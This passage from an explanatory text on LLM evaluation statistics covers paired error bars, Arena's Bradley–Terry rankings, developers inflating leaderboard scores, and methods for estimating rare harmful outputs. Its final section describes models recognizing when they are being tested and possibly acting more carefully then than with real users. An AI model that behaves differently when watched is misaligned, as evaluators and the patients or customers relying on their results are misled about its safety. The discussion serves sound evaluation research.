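If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Reaching that without pairing would take twice as many prompts. To get this benefit, the evaluator has to subtract the results prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences. Two separately published error bars don't contain enough information to calculate this, so overlapping bars don't prove that two models are tied.

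Miller also gives a formula for how many prompts a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none,

n = 7.85 · V/δ²

where V is the variance of the differences on single prompts. In Miller's example V is 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Win-or-loss verdicts are noisier. V is 0.25 in the example with two models, so the evaluator would need about 2,200 prompts. With the same V, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, and MT-Bench's 80 a difference of about 16.

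Comparing more models produces more false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences by chance.

### Several answers to each prompt

A chat model's answers vary, so part of the error comes from which answer it happened to give. If the evaluator collects K answers to each prompt and averages their verdicts,

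variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance between answers/K) / n

Miller calculates the effect of sampling several answers per question for a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds.

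In that example, 500 prompts with four answers each are as informative as 1,000 prompts with one answer each, but require twice as many answers. Adding prompts is more efficient than collecting more answers per prompt, unless the prompts take a long time to write, such as when a physician has to spend a day on each one. If prompts have several answers each, the evaluator should average the answers to each prompt before calculating the error bar, because treating all 2,000 answers as independent results makes the error bar too narrow.

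*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources of error across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models. When models were paired on the same questions, the variation between a model's answers to the same question was usually the larger source. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

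These tests have answers that a program can check, but on open-ended prompts the grader's verdict may vary too. The evaluator can average several verdicts on each answer in the same way. Pairing helps less when two models have different strengths, as Ada and Bix do, because their results on the same prompts are less correlated.

Miller advises against removing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A model that gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at temperature zero, always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. The score would also describe a setting that users may never encounter.

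### How repetition shrinks a prompt set

The formula for the standard error assumes that each prompt adds new information. If a language model wrote ten variations on each of 80 requests, a chat model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. When a set of n prompts comes in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally precise:

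effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · r )

With 800 prompts in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 216. The standard error of a 50% win rate is then 3.4 points instead of 1.8. The effective sample size would be 800 if the correlation were 0 and 80 if it were 1.

Adding more variations barely helps. Doubling the set to 1,600 prompts raises the effective sample size from 216 to only 239 if we write 20 variations on each request instead of ten, but to 432 if we add 80 new requests with ten variations each.

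Miller measured the effect on real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its standard error grew by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

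An evaluator doesn't need to know r to make this adjustment, because the clustered standard error that Miller recommends is calculated directly from the results. For every two prompts in the same group, the formula multiplies the amounts by which their scores differ from the average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it, and a positive total widens the error bar. The evaluator still has to decide which prompts to group together, such as those from the same template, document or conversation. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered error is still too small when there are few groups, so ten groups of 80 prompts remain a weak test even if the formula gives a narrow error bar.

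### From votes to one strength per model

A site with 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs, far too many for a reader to study one by one. The Bradley–Terry model summarizes them by giving each model a single strength, θ. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B) )

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C in two thirds (odds of 2 to 1). Under this formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them.

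Now suppose visitors do compare A with C, and A wins only 70%. No three strengths can match all three results. The fitting procedure chooses the strengths that make the complete set of votes most probable. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, it gives:

| Pair | Share of votes for the first model | Share according to the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 58% |
| B and C | 67% | 65% |
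| A and C | 70% | 72% |

The votes on A and C have changed the estimate for A and B. This lets a ranking use sparse data, but it also makes a model's rating against its closest rival depend partly on votes that didn't involve that rival.

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−gap/400) )

| Gap in rating points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
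|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every predicted win rate the same. A 20-point lead is so small that you would need about 2,400 votes comparing the two models directly to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Arena's scale comes from chess, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Arena doesn't use the Elo method. Elo gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a chat model doesn't change, so Arena weights old and new votes equally.

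### Arena's weights and rank intervals

Arena doesn't show every pair of models equally often. In the 2024 method, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. They then weighted each vote by 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. Suppose one pair has a 10% chance of appearing and another has 1%. Out of 10,000 votes, the first pair receives about 1,000, each with a weight of 10, and the second receives about 100, each with a weight of 100, so both contribute about the same total weight.

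The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the votes perfectly. Without them, a model's strength would depend on which opponents the site paired it with most often. If the formula were exact, the strengths would converge to the same values with or without the weights. The drawback of weighting is that a few votes on a rarely shown pair can have a large influence.

Chiang and colleagues calculated the intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the formula only approximates the true win rates. A model's rank is then 1 plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Here are four invented models:

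| Model | Interval for its rating | Models entirely above it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,495 to 1,505 | None | 1 |
| Q | 1,488 to 1,500 | None | 1 |
| R | 1,480 to 1,490 | P | 2 |
| S | 1,470 to 1,485 | P and Q | 3 |

The method is designed so that it probably won't rank any model worse than it deserves, but it can easily rank one better than it deserves. If S had few votes and an interval from 1,450 to 1,505, it would share first place with P and Q. A model ranked first with a wide interval may therefore be there only because it has few votes so far.

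Wang criticizes giving each model a single error bar, because this mixes comparisons with different amounts of noise. Two versions of the same model may answer most prompts similarly, so a paired comparison can detect a small difference between them that their separate error bars would hide. The table of ranks therefore can't replace a direct comparison of the two models a buyer is considering.

### When the assumptions fail

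The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number can describe each chat model. This fails when models are good at different things. Suppose visitors send equal numbers of writing, coding and advice prompts, and the models rank A, B, C on writing; B, C, A on coding; and C, A, B on advice. If the better model always wins, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts. The best-fitting ratings are equal, so Bradley–Terry predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of the actual two thirds. Separate ratings for each kind of prompt would show these differences, and the evaluator could reweight them for the intended use.

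Automated graders may create inconsistencies of their own. The Bradley–Terry model implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' preferences broke this rule by more than chance on every dataset tested, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. These were the models' own preferences on dilemmas such as whom a driverless car should save. The result is a reason to check a grader for cycles, but it doesn't show how often cycles change a ranking of chat models.

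An evaluator can check whether the choice of formula affects the ranking by ranking the models in other ways. *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive dashboards, compared several methods on 3,325 automated verdicts covering eight models. A formula based on the bell curve and a plain average of win rates both gave the same order as Bradley–Terry. Weighting topics equally changed the order of only two models, and their Bradley–Terry intervals overlapped.

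The number of tasks mattered more. Rankings from random sets of 25 tasks had an average agreement of 0.81, where 1 means the same order, and those from sets of 100 averaged 0.945. The second figure is inflated because there were only 120 tasks, so any set of 100 includes most of them.

The third assumption is that the votes are a fair sample. Weighting corrects for how often Arena shows each pair, but not for who visits or which visitors vote. The usual intervals also treat votes as independent, so 200 votes from one person count as much as 200 from different people. Private testing before release can also bias the sample by letting developers select their best-scoring variants.

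### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ranking to confirm that the order has changed.

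Removing two votes (0.003%) from one set of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. The new leader had lost both of those votes to much weaker opponents, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses have a large effect because the formula predicts that the stronger model will win nearly every time.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
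| Arena, automated verdicts | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena for web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, automated verdicts | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The finding is strong evidence that the top two models were practically tied. If removing two votes can close a gap, the gap is far smaller than its standard error and is not a good reason to choose one model over the other. Arena's interval-based ranks help, but removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place.

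Huang and colleagues picked the two votes because removing them would change the result, so the whole ranking isn't necessarily arbitrary. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset in the table, the top model stayed first in all 100. The two votes weren't necessarily mistakes either. A later model, GPT-5.1, judged them untypical of what most users would prefer, but whoever cast them may simply have had unusual taste.

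Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were more robust because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, which differed widely in quality. They also found that rankings are more fragile when ratings are close, and a site that ranks many models will nearly always have close ratings somewhere near the top.

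### Failures too rare for an average

A model could win 60% of its comparisons and still recommend a dangerous dose once in 10,000 conversations. That failure would probably not appear in AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

Suppose an evaluator checks 3,000 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q)^3,000. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. In general, the 95% bound after n clean results is about 3/n. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean results.

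Kaur calculates how much a run with no failures should change someone's mind. If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps to decide between them. The same kind of test is useful for more common failures, since 299 clean prompts are enough to put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1%.

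Even a diverse set of prompts can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a perfectly representative set of 3,000 prompts still has a 74% chance of containing no failures. Diversity does help justify treating the prompts as independent. If the 3,000 prompts were 300 requests with ten variations each, and the model handled all the variations of a request alike, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1% rather than 0.1%.

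A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when it is sent many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe.

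### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

The simplest method is to test the model in situations where failures are likely, then multiply the failure rate by how often those situations occur. Suppose patients mention a dangerous symptom in one conversation out of 1,000, and a hospital tests 3,000 such conversations without a failure. The failure rate in those conversations is probably below 0.1%, or at most one failure per million conversations overall. The hospital would have needed to test three million ordinary conversations to get the same bound. But the result covers only this symptom, and the hospital has to know how often patients mention it.

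Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes the failure itself more common. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this altered version, and then correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = average of [ (probability under the original ÷ probability under the altered version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not) ]

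Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Finding one harmful answer by sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers on average. In the experiments, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates.

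Each estimate applies to one prompt, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator therefore still needs many prompts. The method also needs a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, so a company that buys access to a closed model can't use it.

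*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of building an altered version. The method starts many answers, pauses at intervals, and puts more computation into the unfinished answers that look closest to a failure. This requires a good way to tell which unfinished answers are likely to fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict how bad the worst case will be once a model receives many more prompts. They estimate the chance of failure on each test prompt, even if the model never failed on it, and look at the ten highest values. The highest chance, once mathematically transformed, tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend the line to the scale of real use.

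Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance of failure among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to certify that a model meets an exact limit. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful output, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

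The forecast also depends on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a forecast based on English prompts can't predict failures that occur only in Portuguese.

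## Keeping the score meaningful when developers aim at it

Once a ranking influences sales and investment, developers have a reason to raise their score by any means that works. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, quotes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers can raise an open-ended score without making the model more useful. They can test many variants and publish only the one that happened to score highest, train on prompts like those in the test, or teach the model a style that judges like.

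Developers can inflate a score without cheating. A company that tries ten versions of its email assistant and keeps the top scorer is doing ordinary development, but that version's score may still be too high.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, and the standard error of each measured rating is 10 points. Luck pushes some ratings up and others down. If the developer publishes only the highest, it will read about 1,215 on average. This inflation is called selection bias, and for equally good variants its expected size is

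excess = c × standard error

where c is the average value of the highest of N independent draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | c | Excess with a standard error of 10 | Excess after 3,000 votes on each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

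The last column uses Singh and colleagues' formula for the standard error of an Arena rating, about 347/√n after n votes, which gives 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. An excess of 15 points raises an expected win rate from 50% to 52%, which a user would hardly notice, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

New votes on the chosen variant don't carry the excess, because they played no part in the choice. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. If the site collects another 1,200 and pools them with the old ones, the expected excess halves to about 8 points, whereas counting only the new votes removes it entirely.

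The same thing happens inside a company that compares ten equally good versions of its chatbot on 500 prompts. Each win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the highest win rate would be about 3.4 points too high on average. When all versions answer the same prompts, their errors are correlated, and the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. If r is 0.5, the excess is 2.4 points. The company can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

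### Private testing on Arena

To find out how many unreleased models developers were testing, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate ranking for models that read images included another 16 from Meta.

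These counts are approximate. One of the Meta attributions rests on a single reply, and several of Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the number of variants would still matter unless most of the attributions were wrong.

The researchers also submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who submitted both and published only the better score would have gained those four places by luck.

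*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (as the site was then called), correctly answers that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals extend about 20 points either side of each score, so if they are the usual 95% intervals, the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. LMArena also complained that the researchers had left the intervals out, and the revised paper includes them. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection about selection, since choosing the higher of two scores is a problem precisely because the difference between them is noise.

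In a second trial, two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant.

### How large is the advantage?

The two sides disagreed most sharply about a simulation of the gain from private testing. The original version of the paper claimed about 100 points. The revised version's summary still gives 100 points for ten variants, but its main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants that differ in quality. The figure of 100 seems to be left over from the original, so 50 is the one to use.

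In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation drew the variants' scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. A wider curve would have given a larger gain. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and reports a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Little dispute remains about identical variants. The revised paper gives 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, using a formula that somewhat overestimates for numbers this small, and the table above gives 14. Both figures are far below 100, and both fall to zero as new votes replace the old ones.

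When variants really differ, the dispute is about what counts as bias. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a developer tests 50 of them with 3,000 votes each, the top scorer will be rated about 47 points above the average variant (the paper's approximation gives 56). About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in how often Arena's visitors prefer the variant, and only about 4 are luck that fresh votes would remove.

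Singh and colleagues call all of the gain selection bias and point out that it never vanishes. *Feedback on Figure 7* replies that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena is right about the statistics, because a variant that voters really prefer has earned its higher rating. But the variant that suits Arena's voters best may not be the one that would serve a clinic or a law firm best. A rival that had to choose a variant without Arena's votes is also at a disadvantage, even if its models are just as good on average.

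### Training on similar prompts

Live prompts don't fully prevent developers from training on the test, because people often ask the same things, and a developer with one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the total by 20% on average. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

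Large developers see many more of these prompts. By one estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers who run their own models receive every prompt sent to those models, and each private variant brings in more. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

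To measure how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of training, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Arena. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

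| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, far more than chance could produce on 500 prompts. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an automated grader instead of human votes, so the experiment can't show that Arena data raises a model's rating on Arena. The researchers had justified using Arena-Hard in place of Arena by noting that the two sets of rankings correlate at 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations.

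MMLU doesn't show whether the gain was narrow either, because it measures knowledge, and a model can become much better at writing emails without knowing more. The missing experiment would test the same three versions on open-ended prompts from another source and have people judge the answers. If the 70% version won there too, Arena conversations would be good training material. If it won only on Arena's prompts, training on them would have raised the model's score but improved little else.

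According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has kept only a limited number of votes on its most frequent prompts since July 2025, which removes about 10% of all votes. The rule appears from its description to compare exact text, so votes on reworded versions of a popular prompt probably still count.

### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement was about which models count as open. LMArena rejected a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the site's activity and gave the share of open models as 40.9%. The revised paper reports separate shares of the data for fully open-source models (8.9%) and for models whose developers publish only the weights (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

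It is harder to settle whether every developer had the same chance to test in private. LMArena says anyone could submit variants as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those nine were submitted for the study itself, and the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena also promised to state "explicitly" in future that developers could test several variants, so the earlier policy evidently hadn't made this clear and may have mainly helped developers who already knew.

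Singh, Nan and colleagues haven't withdrawn their main findings. Their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, still included the trial with identical models, the unequal access to data and the Arena-Hard result.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also describes a problem that received less attention, the removal of old models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort a ranking when the prompts change. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If D is removed before the second kind becomes common, its rating reflects only the tasks it was bad at, and this also changes the ratings of the models it was compared with. Something similar could happen on Arena, where the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April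 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model was good at Russian but was removed early, its rating would barely reflect that skill.

### How Arena's rules have changed

Arena accepted part of the criticism. In its policy of May 27, LMArena (2025) promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking and a list of retired models. Under the same policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

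In September 2025, Arena replaced this with the "preliminary" label, which applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, regardless of the number of variants. That closes a loophole, since the expected excess from ten variants is almost as large as from eleven. But the new rule is vaguer about when Arena removes the label. It requires "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000, and it doesn't commit Arena to discarding the old ones. Votes from private testing could therefore still inflate the score slightly after the label is removed.

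The April 30 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can enter the ranking, whereas the target under the 2025 policy was normally 3,000. With 1,000 votes, the expected excess from ten identical variants is about 17 points. In the 2026 versions, Arena promises "a fraction" of the data collected on the site, which is a weaker commitment than all the ranking votes.

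Arena has still not made the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which were to publish the score of every variant it tests and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. It still shares the results of private tests only with the developer, lets the developer withdraw a variant, and sets no fixed limit.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a different model with almost the same name appeared near the top of Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta had customized the ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to suit people's preferences and should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and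 added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Meta acknowledged optimizing a version of Maverick for the benchmark, and that the unmodified version did much worse. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place.

Collecting new votes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because visitors preferred the experimental model's answers. The ranking was accurate for a model that customers couldn't get. An evaluator has to check that the model under test is the one customers get, which is easy with downloadable weights but hard when the model runs on its developer's servers.

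Arena now requires a developer who reveals a model on the site shortly before its release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena, and it removes the model from the ranking if they differ. The April 2026 policy also let developers choose a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), which they could have used to make a model friendlier on Arena than in their own products. The current policy no longer contains the sentence that let developers choose a system prompt.

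### Adjusting for style

A developer who reads Arena's votes will soon learn what voters like to look at. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, mentions bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. Arena tries to separate this kind of appeal from the content. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adjusts for length and for Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It works much like AlpacaEval's length control, with an extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula:

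P(A beats B) = logistic( θ_A − θ_B + φ · d )

Here d measures how much the two answers differ in style, and φ is how strongly that difference affects votes. In practice, each style feature has its own term. Suppose models A and B have equally good content, but A's heavier formatting makes the last term 0.3. A wins 57% of the votes, and without that term its rating would be about 52 points higher than B's. With the term, style accounts for A's advantage, and the models get equal ratings.

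The ranking changed when Li and colleagues adjusted for style. They had wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and they found that style was part of the reason.

Like length control, style control can't separate superficial appeal from usefulness. Numbered steps may win votes because they look organized or because they make a recipe easier to follow, and style control removes both effects. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds, after newer models became more emotionally expressive. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

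A correction that works in one setting may not work in another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected its ranking of models that search the web differently, and went back to the ordinary formula for that ranking. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into people's one-to-one chats. These votes had two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time among the things its ranking corrects for, since people may mark down an answer that keeps them waiting.

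No such term can detect a confidently stated falsehood. In an experiment described in *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the researchers asked for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, automated graders became considerably better at judging facts. Crowd workers did not improve significantly, and they may not have known which answers were false.

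*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports a similar weakness in automated graders, whose preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. If the employee with the difficult email asks about their legal rights, the best protection is to check the legal claims, because a developer can't pass that check by changing the formatting.

### Who pays for the ranking

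Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and "model labs", according to its *FAQ*. It therefore ranks some of its own customers, or companies it would like as customers. Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models.

This doesn't show that Arena favours anyone, and Arena has a reason to be fair, because a ranking that people stopped believing would be worth little to it. But Arena decides several things that affect the results, such as how many variants a developer may test and how often the site shows each model. A developer who pays for evaluations and also tests 20 variants has an advantage that the public can't see. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes both Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators because each hides at least part of its procedure.

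The critics have interests too. Cohere, which led *The Leaderboard Illusion*, competes with the companies at the top of Arena, and the paper discloses that its authors began the study after their own models had appeared less often than they expected. It is therefore better to rely on the parts that others can check, such as the arithmetic of selection bias, which is the same whoever does it.

### What each defence costs

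Most ways of making a score harder to target also make the test harder to repeat or harder for outsiders to examine.

| Defence | Cost in repeatability | Effect on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | High, because later models get different prompts | Good if the evaluator publishes used prompts |
| A private, fixed set | Low for the owner, but nobody else can repeat the test | Poor, because outsiders can't inspect the prompts |
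| Disclosing every tested variant | None | Better, because readers can estimate the selection bias |
| Several graders | Moderate, because a grader may be withdrawn | Good if the evaluator publishes the instructions |

Fresh prompts work best against memorization but do little against a developer who has learned what kinds of questions people ask, as the repeated prompts on Arena show. To compare a new model fairly with an old one, the evaluator also has to run the old one on the new prompts, which is impossible once its developer has shut it down.

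A private set of prompts can leak the first time it is used. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the prompts there, and the developer could keep them. Even a developer who never looks at the prompts can use the scores to select a model, for example by submitting 50 variants and keeping the one that scores best. The owner of a private set should therefore limit how often each developer can use it.

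Cheng (2025), in *Position*, proposes a compromise for a system called PeerBench. It would keep a bank of questions, replace some of them at regular intervals, and publish its records only after a delay. Outsiders could then check old prompts for errors or favouritism without helping anyone prepare for the current test. But they would find any fault late, perhaps after a company had bought the wrong model.

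Disclosure is the easiest defence against selection bias. Willison suggests a footnote beside each leading model that gives the number of variants its developer tested and all their scores. If 21 variants all scored within a few points of one another, the developer has a consistently good model, but if one scored far above the rest, its score may be due more to luck or to careful tuning for Arena than to the model's quality. Developers would probably dislike revealing unreleased work, but the footnote could use code names. The footnote wouldn't cover variants that a developer had tested on its own copy of the benchmark.

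Using several graders makes it harder to raise a model's score by tuning it to one grader's taste. If one grader rewards long answers and another doesn't, padding raises the combined score less. But graders share many preferences, which weakens this protection. Four of the five graders that Soumik tested favoured Markdown, so a developer could have gained higher scores from most of them by adding headings and bold text.

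A different approach is to look at which models people pay for. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who recommends the usage figures of OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. These companies have real tasks and lose money if they choose badly, so their choices are hard to game. But usage also reflects price, and Willison warns that one large customer could change the ranking by switching models. Reiter (2025), who admits to some cynicism, suspects that researchers in the field want numbers and don't much care whether those numbers predict real-world usefulness.

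### Models that recognize a test

All these defences assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. That assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's own tests of the model, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

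Recognizing a test probably has little effect on a model's answers to many requests. A model that can write a good email has no obvious reason to write a worse one outside the test. Recognition is more likely to distort the score when the test measures how careful the model is. A model might ask a patient about a dangerous symptom if the conversation looks like a safety test, but give a quick, reassuring answer if it looks like ordinary chat. The hospital's test would then overstate how safe the model is.

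Realistic prompts remove the most obvious clues that the model is being tested. A message with spelling mistakes, a pasted email and much of the background missing looks less like a test than a tidy question with one hidden trap. Real conversations are better still, because nobody wrote them to test the model.

Realistic wording only partly keeps a model from recognizing a test, because other details can reveal it. An invented employee has no earlier conversations, the attached files may contradict one another, and a link may lead nowhere. The most serious situations are the hardest to take from real logs, so the evaluator usually has to stage them. As models get better at spotting such details, a prompt that seemed realistic last year may no longer be convincing.

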